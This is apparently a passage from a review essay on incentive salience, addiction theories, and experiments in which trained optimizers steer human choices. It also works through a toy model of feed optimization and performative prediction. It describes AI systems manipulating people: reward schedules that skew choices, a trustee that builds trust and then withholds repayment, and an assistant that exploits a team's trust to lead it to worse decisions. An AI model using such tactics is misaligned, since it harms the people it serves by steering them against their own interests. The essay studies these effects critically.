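McClure, Daw and Montague took a first step towards a mathematical model of incentive salience by equating it with learned value, the *V* of temporal-difference learning. In their model, how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the rewards that followed it in the past. If the reward becomes better or worse, the cue's pull cannot change until the animal experiences the reward again.

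Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, add a second input. Learned value stays in memory, and each time the animal meets a cue, its current bodily or brain state adjusts the reward that goes with the cue. The size of the adjustment depends on the *gain*, κ (kappa). The gain is 1 if the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue. Hunger raises the gain for food above 1, and a full stomach lowers it towards 0. With W for wanting, the model is

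$$W(\text{now}) = \tilde{r} + \gamma V(\text{next})$$

where the adjusted reward $\tilde{r}$ takes one of two forms:

$$\tilde{r} = \kappa r \quad \text{(multiplicative)} \qquad\qquad \tilde{r} = r + \log \kappa \quad \text{(additive)}$$

When κ is 1, both forms leave r unchanged and wanting equals learned value, as in the model of McClure, Daw and Montague.

Suppose a rat has learned one cue for sugar water and another for disgustingly salty water. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, the two cues have values of about 1.25 and −1.25 by the end of learning. The table uses natural logarithms and assumes no further reward.

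| Gain κ | Sugar cue, κr | Salt cue, κr | Salt cue, r + log κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −3.55 |
| 1 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 2.50 | −2.50 | −0.56 |
| 5 | 6.25 | −6.25 | 0.36 |

Multiplication works well for sugar. A hungry rat with κ = 2 wants it twice as much, and a full one with κ = 0.1 hardly wants it. But multiplication fails for a rat that badly needs salt, because κ is always positive and can't turn the salt cue's negative value into a positive one. With κ = 5, the cue would become five times as repulsive. The additive form raises the cue's value, and the cue becomes attractive once κ passes about 3.5.

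A negative κ would also make the cue attractive, but it would reverse the ranking of different salt solutions. Suppose three strengths of salt water have values of −0.25, −0.75 and −1.25. Multiplying by −1 makes the worst one the best. Adding log 5 (about 1.61) instead gives 1.36, 0.86 and 0.36, so the mildest is still the best. Zhang and colleagues think that real reversals often keep the original order.

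Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, produced a reversal of this kind. (Mike Robinson is not the Robinson who developed the addiction theory.) A metal lever slid out of the wall just before rats received a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

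After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these animals had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found such strong salt disgusting. The sugar lever attracted them no more than before, and they kept ignoring the third one. Later tasting the salt and liking it did not make the salt lever more attractive. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever was partly repulsive again, even though they hadn't tasted such strong salt since the test.

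If wanting were the same as learned value, the rats would have avoided the lever until they had tasted salt in their new state. This experiment therefore separates wanting from learned value. Unlike Wyvell's experiment, it does not separate wanting from liking, because a lack of sodium makes salt more pleasant as well as more wanted, and most of the rats eventually made liking faces at the lever itself.

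An animal that plans ahead could also have reacted correctly to the lever without tasting the salt, if it knew that the lever meant salt and could work out that salt would now be good. Zhang and colleagues accept that a planning model by Daw, Niv and Dayan might explain such a change, but reply that in their own theory the cue itself becomes attractive, beyond what it signals. They also find it odd that a planner would work out the value of a goal and then abandon that goal as soon as the cue disappeared, as rats do in experiments like Wyvell's.

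Zhang and colleagues' model also predicts how wanting changes across a sequence of cues. Suppose a first tone is followed by a second tone and then by sugar worth 1, with γ at 0.9. The gain applies only to the reward directly ahead, so wanting is 0.9 at the first tone and κ at the second. If κ rises from 1 to 3, the second tone becomes three times as attractive and the first doesn't change. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Neurons there normally responded most to the first tone, as a prediction-error model implies. Amphetamine, or a series of large doses of it a month earlier, shifted their response towards the second tone. This shift was present from the second tone's first presentations, and the response to sugar didn't change.

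Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, need only multiplication. They multiply the amount of a nutrient by *motivation*, which is the level the body needs minus the level it has. Salt therefore repels a rat with too much sodium, whose motivation is negative, and attracts a rat with too little, whose motivation is positive. So the additive form is needed only if κ must be positive. However, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* mentions earlier work suggesting that taste and bodily state do combine additively.

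The two models differ on whether a burst of wanting affects learned value. In Zhang and colleagues' model it does not, because learned value is kept separate from bodily state. In van Swieten and Bogacz's model, motivation also multiplies the prediction error. They set motivation at 0.2 for an animal near balance and 2 for one that lacks sodium, so the same surprise produces an error ten times as large in the second animal. If loneliness works like a lack of salt, a person who turns to a chatbot when lonely would want it more at the time and also learn to value it faster. This is a long extrapolation from rats and salt, though.

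It is also unclear how much κ depends on dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found no effect on salt appetite from blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, but inactivating the nucleus accumbens itself did reduce the motivation for salt.

### When the gain stays high

A sodium-deprived rat wants strong salt only until its body recovers. *Incentive sensitization*, Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, describes wanting that stays amplified for years.

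Repeated drug use weakens some of a drug's effects (tolerance) and strengthens others (*sensitization*). According to Robinson and Berridge, the dopamine system of vulnerable people becomes more reactive to the drug and its cues, but not necessarily overactive the rest of the time. Wanting comes in bursts when they see a cue or vividly imagine taking the drug, and stress or excitement can make the bursts stronger. Wanting also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight until it is nearly over and they can soon have one.

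Susceptibility depends on genes, sex, hormones and past stress, among other things. Between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, but fewer than 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain go on to use them problematically. The pattern of use also matters. Rats that take cocaine in binges with pauses between them become sensitized and behave more like addicts than rats with continuous access for six hours or more a day.

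Sensitization can last for months or years after the last dose. Tolerance may hide it for the first few days or weeks, which could help explain why craving is often stronger after a month without a drug than in the first few days.

In this theory, wanting can grow even if liking stays the same. Suppose a drug always gives a pleasure of 1, and the user has learned to expect 1. If her gain rises from 1 to 3, she wants the drug three times as much as before, although she still correctly expects a pleasure of 1. In Redish's model, by contrast, the learned value itself becomes wrong. A ten-year study of drinkers fits the idea of a rising gain. Among those who developed an alcohol use disorder, wanting increased while liking "remained high and stable". Robinson and Berridge say they are partly to blame for the common belief that liking must decline, because a figure in their original 1993 paper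 showed it declining.

In extreme cases an animal can want something that only hurts it. Researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, while rats touched a rod that gave them mild shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept coming back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Berridge (2023) argues that desire can form even for outcomes that are "remembered and predicted to be bad".

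### Sensitization without a drug of abuse

Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain drug addiction. They now believe that some people also become sensitized without drugs, through an activity such as gambling. In brain scans, compulsive gamblers react more strongly to gambling cues than other people do, and studies of binge eating and compulsive sexual behaviour show similar patterns. But these studies compare people who already have a problem with people who don't, so they can't show whether the strong reaction came before the problem.

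Parkinson's patients provide better evidence of cause and effect. Without medication, they are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop a behavioural addiction. But up to 45% of those who take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, may develop strong new urges that can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, sex, eating or internet use. Some patients take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and some of them visit several neurologists to get it. These patients don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do. This evidence shows that a brain change caused by a drug can make ordinary activities compulsive, but not that an activity can cause the same change.

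File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, looked for the same pattern in a survey that included social media. They asked 749 people about four kinds of substance and ten behaviours, and followed up on those that participants said they had done too much in the past year. Participants imagined the activity, then rated how good they would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist or stop, which was the study's measure of wanting. Heavier use went with more wanting before the activity (standardized coefficient 0.23), during it (0.18) and especially after it (0.48), when participants imagined abstaining for a day. The coefficients for liking were −0.09 before the activity and −0.07 during it.

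This fits the theory, but the survey has no data from before people's use became heavy. People who already found an activity hard to resist may have done it more. The measure of wanting is also close to a measure of having a problem, since compulsive behavior is almost by definition hard to stop.

Uncertainty can also increase wanting. Rats are more attracted to a cue that brings a reward half the time than to one that always does. Temporal-difference learning predicts the opposite, because for a reward of 1 the learned values of the two cues should be 0.5 and 1. To fit this result, the gain κ in the multiplicative model would have to be more than twice as large for the uncertain cue as for the reliable one. Zhang and colleagues don't make κ depend on uncertainty, so choosing such a gain describes the finding without explaining it. Uncertain rewards also made rats react more strongly to amphetamine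 later, much as earlier doses of a drug do.

A video feed offers uncertain rewards, because the next clip may be wonderful or dull. If people respond to uncertainty as rats do, a feed with some bad clips could attract a viewer more than one with only good clips, even though she would enjoy the mixed feed less.

### Relief, habit and choice

The older *opponent-process theory* explains addiction as an attempt to relieve distress. A drug causes pleasure, and the brain responds with an opposing process that restores balance. With repeated use, the pleasure stays the same, but the opposing process becomes stronger and lasts longer. If the pleasure is 10 and the opposing process starts at −2, the user first feels 8. Once the opposing process grows to −9, she feels 1 while the drug is working and −9 after it wears off. By then she takes the drug mainly for relief.

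George Koob and colleagues have linked this distress to a stress chemical called CRF, and some researchers add that addicted people have too little dopamine activity. Robinson and Berridge reply that pleasant events such as eating also release CRF, and that rats seek stimulation of their own CRF systems. Some studies find fewer dopamine receptors of one type in people with addictions, but others don't, and heavy drug use may have caused the loss.

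Relapse is a clearer test. People often relapse months after withdrawal is over, but an addiction that was mainly an escape from distress should end when the distress does. Cocaine is also highly addictive, although its withdrawal can be fairly mild and short. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for relief, and they think withdrawal may also increase the gain. However, they are defending their own theory in their review, and relapse after withdrawal doesn't rule out relief as the main motive for someone who is still using.

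They also doubt that habit alone can explain addiction. Addicts often have to find money and a new supplier under difficult conditions, and an automatic routine can't solve new problems like these. This is an objection to habit as a complete theory, so it doesn't rule out the conflict between habit and judgement in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

Other theorists argue that addiction is a choice like any other. Users respond to incentives and threats and often choose when to take the drug, and many who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. Robinson and Berridge accept all of this, but they think strong wanting acts through choice and distorts it, as severe hunger does. Someone may resist many times and still give in eventually. If she has a 99% chance of resisting each cue, independently of the others, her chance of resisting a hundred in a row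 is about 37%.

| Account | Why use continues | When relapse is most likely | What happens to liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive sensitization | Cues trigger excessive wanting | On meeting a cue, even years later | It may stay the same or fall |
| Opponent process | Use relieves distress | While distress lasts | Net pleasure falls |
| Choice | Use seems the best option at the time | When the alternatives get worse | No particular change |

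Sensitized users also respond to incentives, so evidence of that response can't distinguish sensitization from choice. A better test is to ask people how much they expect to enjoy something and then see how hard they work for it. If people choose what seems best to them, a cue should increase their effort only by changing what they expect to gain or lose, whereas under incentive sensitization it can increase effort without changing those expectations.

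### What behaviour reveals

If wanting can separate from expected and felt pleasure, a person's choices reveal decision utility but may be a poor guide to how much she expects to enjoy something or does enjoy it. *The Addict in Us all* extends this to people without an addiction. It distinguishes desires that come from incentive salience, including everyday appetites for food, drink and sex, from desires based on what a person believes to be valuable. The first kind can move her regardless of what she judges worthwhile, so her behaviour may also be weak evidence of the values she endorses.

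Most response signals record choices. Suppose a viewer has learned to expect a reward of 1 from phoning a friend and 0.5 from a video feed, and she wants each option in proportion to its expected reward multiplied by a gain. If both gains are 1, she phones the friend. If a notification arrives while she is bored, and boredom raises her gain for the feed to 3, her wanting for the feed rises to 1.5 and she opens it. The system logs a success, although she still expects less reward from the feed than from the call and would enjoy it less.

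An optimizer that decides when to send notifications could learn to exploit this without measuring boredom or pleasure. It would only need to find that people open more notifications sent at certain hours or after certain patterns of use. If the gain is high at those times, the optimizer's score would rise even if nobody came to value or enjoy the feed more.

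## Laboratory experiments that train an optimizer to steer human choices

An optimizer can change what a person expects from an option by controlling when ordinary rewards arrive, without using a drug or a larger reward. In several experiments that measured the size of this effect, researchers gave a computer program control over part of a short game and scored the program on what the players did.

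### A game with equal rewards

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) sets out the game that most of this work uses. A player chooses between two options 100 times. After each choice, she sees whether the option she chose carried a reward, but not whether the other one did. Before each choice, a program decides which options carry a reward. Its goal is to get her to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so it can't simply assign more to the target.

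This rule makes both options offer the same number of rewards, but the player can still find fewer of them on one option. If she picks the target while a reward is waiting on the other option, she misses that reward and never learns of it. Suppose she picks the target 80% of the time. If the program scatters the other option's 25 rewards at random, she will find about 5 of them. If it places them only on trials where she is 95% likely to pick the target, she will find one or two. Her learned value for the other option will then be low, and it will accurately reflect what she has experienced.

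Dan and Loewenstein wanted to compare two ways of designing such a schedule. *Choice architecture*, the approach behind "nudging", relies on qualitative psychological principles, such as the lasting effect of first impressions. *Choice engineering* uses a mathematical model that predicts each choice to search for the schedule that would most influence the predicted choices.

Dan and Loewenstein tested fixed and responsive reward schedules on simulated players that followed Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates each option's value from prediction errors and picks the option with the higher estimate more often. A schedule based on first impressions, with all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end, produced 55% target choices. An engineered schedule fixed in advance produced 64%, and one that responded to the player's choices produced 70%. But when the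 two schedules were engineered for CATIE, a different model of human choice, they produced only 53% and 52% in the Q-learning players. An optimizer with the wrong model of a person may therefore have little influence on her.

### Training an optimizer on a simulated player

In the first of three stages in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) learned a model of the player from data rather than starting from a theory.

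The researchers trained a recurrent neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played the game with no optimizer involved. The network summarized each player's history in an internal state of at most ten numbers. After each choice, it updated this state based on what the player had picked and whether that choice was rewarded, then gave a probability for each option on the next trial.

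In the second stage, the researchers froze this network and used it as a simulated player. The optimizer was a separate network that chose before each trial whether to put a reward on the target, the other option, both or neither. It scored a point whenever the simulated player picked the target, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise its total score over the whole game, so it could learn to save rewards for later. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with people.

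The third stage involved 157 new people. Instead of making choices itself, the first network now updated its state from each person's choices, and the optimizer used that state to set the next rewards. On average, these people picked the target 70% of the time.

Simulated players had picked it 76.4% of the time, so some of what the optimizer had learned worked only in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the training data. They add that, more generally, an optimizer can push players into situations that were absent from the training data, where the network's predictions are poor.

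A model that predicts people's choices accurately may still be an unrealistic simulated player. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gives an example from a task in which the better option switches partway through. A model that tends to repeat the last choice predicts people's next choices reasonably well, but it doesn't behave as they do when it plays on its own.

Participants earned $0.40 plus a cent for each reward, so nobody could make more than 90 cents. People might explore more carefully if more money were at stake, but someone scrolling through a video feed also has little at stake in each choice.

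### How the schedule worked

Dezfouli and colleagues ran the optimizer against the simulated player again to see what it had learned. In one run, it first rewarded the target repeatedly until the player settled on it. It then rewarded only some of the target choices (*partial reinforcement*), which saved rewards for later and hardly weakened the preference. It also used up the other option's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to choose that option. When the player did choose it, the optimizer briefly rewarded the target more often, which brought the player back to the target.

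Another simulated player tended to alternate. If it tried the other option and got nothing, it usually returned to the target on the next trial. The optimizer learned to put a reward on the other option on that trial, just after the player had left it.

The optimizer can steer the player through ordinary prediction errors. It doesn't need an error signal that expectation cannot cancel, like the D in Redish's model of drugs. It influences which errors she experiences, and her estimates of two equally rewarding options diverge as a result. She could correct the mistake by trying the option she undervalues more often, but she tries it less as her estimate of it falls.

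### Why a schedule for a Q-learner fails on people

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an optimizer on data from Q-learners, then swapped the two optimizers' opponents. The table shows how often each kind of simulated player picked the target.

| Optimizer trained to steer | Against simulated Q-learners | Against simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

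Each optimizer lost most of its advantage over the 50% baseline when tested on the other kind of player. Dezfouli and colleagues measured the 58.1% on the network that imitates people and did not run the Q-learner schedule on real participants.

The schedule for Q-learners gave only a few rewards for the target option in the first half of the game and kept the player from getting the other option's rewards. Towards the end, it used up the other option's rewards and offset any of them that the player found by giving more rewards for the target.

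The way a Q-learner updates its estimates may explain why so few rewards were enough. If it has never been rewarded for choosing the other option, its estimate for that option is 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, one reward raises its estimate for the target from 0 to 0.2. Ten unrewarded choices of the target then lower that estimate to about 0.02, which is still above 0, so the Q-learner still slightly favours the target. A person who had gone unrewarded ten times might well try the other option out of boredom or suspicion. The schedule for people responds to that kind of behaviour, for example with extra target rewards after a player chooses the other option.

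*Models that learn how humans learn*, an earlier paper by Dezfouli and others, also found that the processes behind people's choices were largely inconsistent with Q-learning, including versions tailored to the task. Standard models assume that a prediction error twice as large changes an expectation twice as much. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* that this oversimplifies how people respond to rewards.

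Temporal-difference models of addiction use the same kind of update as Q-learning. They can show that some distortion of learned value is possible, but they only roughly indicate how much an optimizer could influence a real person. An optimizer fitted to behaviour can also exploit habits that no theory has described.

### The choice engineering competition

Dan and Loewenstein invited other researchers to design schedules for their game and tested the entries on 3,521 people, each of whom played against one schedule. Entries competed in two tracks, one for schedules fixed in advance and one for programs that responded to the player.

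Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a news release about the organizers' results, reports that choice engineering won. The most effective schedule used CATIE, which combines several tendencies in human choice, including inertia and exploration. This schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

That conclusion applies only to the fixed schedules, and it may be too strong even for them. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by a competing team, reports that its best fixed schedule produced about 64% target choices and did not differ significantly from the winner. The team had designed the schedule by intuition, clustering the target's rewards early and hiding or delaying the other option's.

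The same team's responsive program beat every entry in both tracks. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that colleagues who tried the team's fixed schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic, so the team wrote a program that gave players a pattern to find. It rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, and shortened the gaps again near the end. If a player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she committed to the target again.

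The 262 people who played against this program picked the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure that Dezfouli and colleagues got with reinforcement learning. The two experiments were separate, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that in a game this simple, a program based on a good hunch about people can do as well as a trained optimizer, which doesn't need anyone to supply the hunch.

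Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake, and that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete. Their experiment can't establish this, because the program also hid the other option's rewards. Players therefore won more often per choice on the target, and ordinary reward learning could explain much of their preference. A better test would compare a regular schedule with an irregular one that paid equally often. It would also be useful to know why these players seemed to like predictability when rats are drawn to uncertain rewards.

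Being steered cost the players money. On average they won about 25 rewards, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

### Steering attention and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same three stages on two other tasks. In one, a *go/no-go* task, people press the space bar when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. The rare shape appeared in 10% of the 350 trials, and the optimizer controlled only which trials those were. The optimizer received no information about the person playing.

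The 139 people who faced the optimizer's sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The optimizer put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but didn't bunch them all together, which would probably have kept people alert. The effect is small, but the optimizer achieved it with one sequence policy for everyone and no control over rewards.

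The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns any part of the tripled amount. People played the investor and the optimizer played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded how 232 people invested when repayments were random, then trained two optimizers on a network fitted to this data.

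One optimizer was trained to maximize its own earnings in a game where a person invests money, the investment is tripled, and the optimizer, as trustee, decides how much to return. Against 209 people, it repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at the start, it returned up to 75% of the tripled sum to encourage them to invest more. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

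The other optimizer's score depended on how close the two players' total earnings were at the end. If the investor sends 10 units, they become 30, and if the trustee returns 10, both finish the round with 20. If the investor sends only 4, she keeps 16 and the trustee has 12, so the trustee ends up behind even if it returns nothing. The optimizer therefore needed to raise people's investments before it could even out the earnings, and it did so by repaying generously early on. Across 155 people, the gap in earnings was smaller than with either the selfish optimizer or random repayments. Both optimizers changed how much people were willing to invest, and whether people benefited depended only on the optimizer's objective.

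A later study, *Learning to Lie*, applied the approach to teams of three people who answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. The assistant learned a model of how the team's trust in it changed and used the model to lead the team to worse decisions.

In all three of Dezfouli's tasks, the researchers finished training the optimizer before testing it on people. In the two-option and trust games, it could respond to a person's choices but couldn't learn from its failures with that person. A commercial feed keeps training on its users while they learn from it, which could make it more effective than these experiments suggest. The researchers also scored their optimizer directly on the behaviour they wanted to produce, so the experiments don't show whether a system scored on watch time or approval would learn similar tactics.

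### Where a preference comes to rest

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues examined how this kind of steering changes the pattern of people's choices in a two-option game and a go/no-go task. They replaced the usual network with one of only four units, which is small enough to interpret.

The method comes from Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. It expresses a player's current preference as a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds that she picks one option over the other:

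$$L = \log \frac{P(\text{option 1})}{P(\text{option 2})}$$

A logit of 0 means she is indifferent. Each outcome moves L up or down, but an outcome may have a *fixed point*, a level of L that it leaves unchanged. If the same outcome kept happening, her preference would settle there, provided the fixed point is stable.

George and colleagues looked at what happens when a player picks a particular option and gets nothing. Without an optimizer, the fixed point for this outcome was −0.24, or a 44% chance of picking one of the options. With an optimizer, it was +1.11, or a 75% chance.

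Suppose a player starts at a logit of 2, an 88% chance of picking the target, and each unrewarded choice moves her logit a fifth of the remaining distance to the fixed point. After ten unrewarded choices, her chance of picking the target falls to 50% if the fixed point is −0.24, but only to 77% if it is 1.11. The higher fixed point would fit the use of partial reinforcement by Dezfouli's optimizer, which could leave many target choices unrewarded while the player still usually picked the target.

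The paper's two published abstracts describe the result differently. One says that optimizers "reshape the entire attractor landscape" of human decisions. The other says that in the two-option game, the fixed points moved significantly for unrewarded choices but not for rewarded ones (p = 0.396). The narrower description is better supported. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for the rare shape moved from −2.81 to +1.32. A fixed point describes what would happen if the same shape kept appearing, and the rare shape seldom does, so a shift this large can correspond to just two extra errors in the original experiment.

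A shift in the fitted network also doesn't prove that the player has changed. An optimizer alters which situations players encounter, and a network fitted to a different mix of situations may have different fixed points even if people learn as before. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test whether players still favoured the target after the game. The experiments measured choices over a few minutes, so they don't show whether steering can produce lasting learned values, let alone change what people endorse.

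George and colleagues report a correlation of −0.60 between a person's fixed points before any steering and her susceptibility. The 36% of people they class as resistant were close to indifferent at the start. The slope was −0.86 logits per logit, which suggests that they measured susceptibility as the change in a fixed point. If so, the correlation may be partly an artefact. People who start low have more room to rise, and subtracting the starting value from the final one produces a negative correlation even when the two are unrelated. If they were unrelated, the slope would be −1, not far from the reported value.

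They also propose an audit of systems that control rewards. An auditor would fit a tiny network to each user's behaviour, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose fixed point lies outside the normal range. If susceptibility is predictable, the auditor could also identify people at risk before any steering begins. But a company could use the same measurement to find the people easiest to steer.

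The audit needs a lot of data about each person. Ji-An and colleagues found that tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to predict choices better than conventional models. Training them with the help of a larger network fitted to many subjects reduced this to about 350 trials in one mouse task and made the method workable with 150 to 200 trials per person.

A video feed user may make that many choices in a few days, but those choices are harder to interpret than choices in the laboratory game, which has two fixed options and a record of every reward. A feed's log doesn't record rewards, so an auditor would first have to decide which of a viewer's choices went unrewarded. The auditor would also need a normal range from people whom no optimizer had steered, which the platform's own users can't provide.

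## A worked model of two learners that change each other

Dezfouli's optimizer had finished training before it interacted with the players, so only the players were still learning. When both sides keep learning, each changes the problem the other has to solve, and the outcome is hard to predict. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), a position paper, argues that researchers should describe such loops with *formal interaction models*, linked equations for how an AI system changes its users' internal state. The very small model below uses numbers invented for illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real behaviour.

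### A person who learns from each visit

The person has a learned value V for opening a service such as a video feed. After each visit she updates it from the reward r by the usual prediction-error rule, simplified by leaving out later rewards:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Whenever she has a free moment, she opens the service with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\kappa V - U)}}$$

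U is the value of doing something else, κ multiplies learned value, V, to give wanting, and β sets how sharply her choice depends on the difference between κV and U. If κV equals U, she opens the service half the time.

If α is 0.2, each reward is 1 and V starts at 0, as with the comedian's clips, her first five errors are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, and V reaches 0.67. (Zhang and colleagues simulate a learning curve of the same shape, equivalent to an α of about 0.28.) With β = 3, κ = 1 and U = 0.8, her chance of opening the service rises from 8% before the first visit to 41% after the fifth. It levels off at 65% as V approaches 1.

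### Why surprise runs out

Each visit changes V by α times the error, so the errors over any number of visits add up to

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n = \frac{V_{\text{final}} - V_{\text{initial}}}{\alpha}$$

For the five visits above, this gives 0.67 / 0.2, or about 3.4, which is indeed the sum of the five errors.

Now suppose that every reward is between 0 and 1. Each update moves V part of the way towards the latest reward, so V can't leave that range either. The errors therefore add up to at most 1 / 0.2 = 5, however often she visits. Over 1,000 visits, the average error is at most 0.005, and it approaches zero as the visits continue.

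The proof doesn't depend on the order of the rewards, so it holds even if an optimizer knows V exactly and picks every clip to surprise her. The optimizer can keep individual errors large by mixing brilliant clips with dull ones, but the disappointments have to cancel the pleasant surprises. Over many visits, the average of V matches the average reward she received, so surprise alone can't make V grow without limit. Redish's term D avoids this limit only because it stops the error from falling to zero.

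A gambler who learns more from wins than from losses partly escapes it too, because her average error need not approach zero.

The limit also applies only to options the person keeps trying. She could go on undervaluing the alternatives to a feed, much as players in the two-option games undervalued the option they rarely chose.

### What can still raise use

Once V has reached 1 and use has levelled off at 65%, something other than surprise has to change for use to rise further.

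The rewards could keep getting better. To produce an error of 0.1 at every visit, they would have to rise by 0.02 each time and would double in 50 visits. A recommender that is still learning someone's tastes might manage this for a while, but it will eventually run out of better clips.

If forgetting shrinks V by a tenth between visits, every visit will always bring a pleasant surprise of about 0.36. But V is only 0.64 when she decides whether to open the service, so use falls to 38%. Forgetting raises use only if she forgets how much she enjoyed the alternative, because that lowers U.

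Changes in κ or U can raise use without any change in what she expects from the service or gets from it:

| Change | κV − U | Chance of opening the service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 65% |
| κ rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.7 | 89% |
| U falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 86% |
| Both | 1.1 | 96% |

A well-timed notification might raise κ for a few minutes. U might fall because her friends have stopped phoning and now post instead, or because she is out of practice on the guitar. A log of her visits can't show which of these happened, because in this model her use depends only on κV − U.

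At least one of the model's predictions looks wrong. She updates V only when she visits, so if someone paid her to stay away, V wouldn't change and she would return to her old level of use as soon as the payments ended. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults in which some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. Their use fell by 39% during the three paid weeks, and six weeks after the payments ended it was still 8% lower than in the control group.

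Forgetting could explain part of this, but someone who opens an app many times a day would relearn V within days. A lasting rise in U, perhaps because people had found other things to do, fits better. A habit that builds up and fades slowly would also fit, but the toy model doesn't include habits.

### Adding the optimizer

The optimizer has adjustable parameters φ (phi) and a score J. Changing φ affects the score directly, through what the person sees today. It also changes the rewards she gets, which change V and therefore how often she comes back. The total effect on the score is

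$$\frac{dJ}{d\varphi} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \varphi} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial V}\,\frac{dV}{d\varphi}$$

The term before the plus sign is the *direct effect*, the change in score if the person stayed the same. The rest is the *learning effect*.

Suppose φ is the amount of bait in the feed, meaning clips that keep people watching for a payoff that never comes. A visit lasts 10 + 10φ minutes and gives a reward of 1 − φ. The score is the viewer's minutes in the app per free moment, which is P times the length of a visit. Without bait, the score is 6.5. At that point, the direct effect of adding bait is +6.5 per unit of φ and the learning effect is −6.9, so the total is −0.4. An optimizer that treats the viewer as fixed will add bait, while one that fully accounts for her learning will add none.

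The table shows what happens if the optimizer sets φ to 0.5.

| | V | Chance of opening | Minutes per visit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bait | 1 | 65% | 10 | 6.5 |
| Bait, before she has learned | 1 | 65% | 15 | 9.7 |
| Bait, after four visits | 0.70 | 43% | 15 | 6.4 |
| Bait, in the long run | 0.50 | 29% | 15 | 4.3 |

A test that ended before she had learned anything would show a gain of 50%, but one that ran until V settled would show a loss of a third.

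In this example, an optimizer that takes her learning into account treats her better than one that ignores it, but that is not true in general. If φ also affects κ or U, the equation gains a term for each, and the score rewards those changes just as much. When κ and V are both 1, use rises from 65% to 71% whether the service gets better (V rises by 0.1), her craving gets stronger (κ rises by 0.1) or her life outside the app gets duller (U falls by 0.1).

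### Retraining on data that the system has changed

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when they do. It calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. One of its examples is recommendations, which shape people's preferences. Companies typically respond to the resulting changes in their data by retraining their models.

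Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe a simple feed. Suppose cooking fans would finish 60% of cooking clips without the feed's influence. The feed predicts the percentage they will finish, and the further its prediction is above 50%, the more it promotes the clips. This promotion raises the percentage they finish by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. If the feed predicts 60%, fans finish 62%. Engineers retrain it to predict 62%, and fans then finish 62.4%. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 62.5%, where it matches the outcome it causes. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

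But the model with the best score predicts 66.7%, and fans then finish 63.3% of clips. The prediction is more than three percentage points too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2333 compared with 0.2344), because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%. In this example, the optimal model exaggerates people's tastes, which makes them more predictable.

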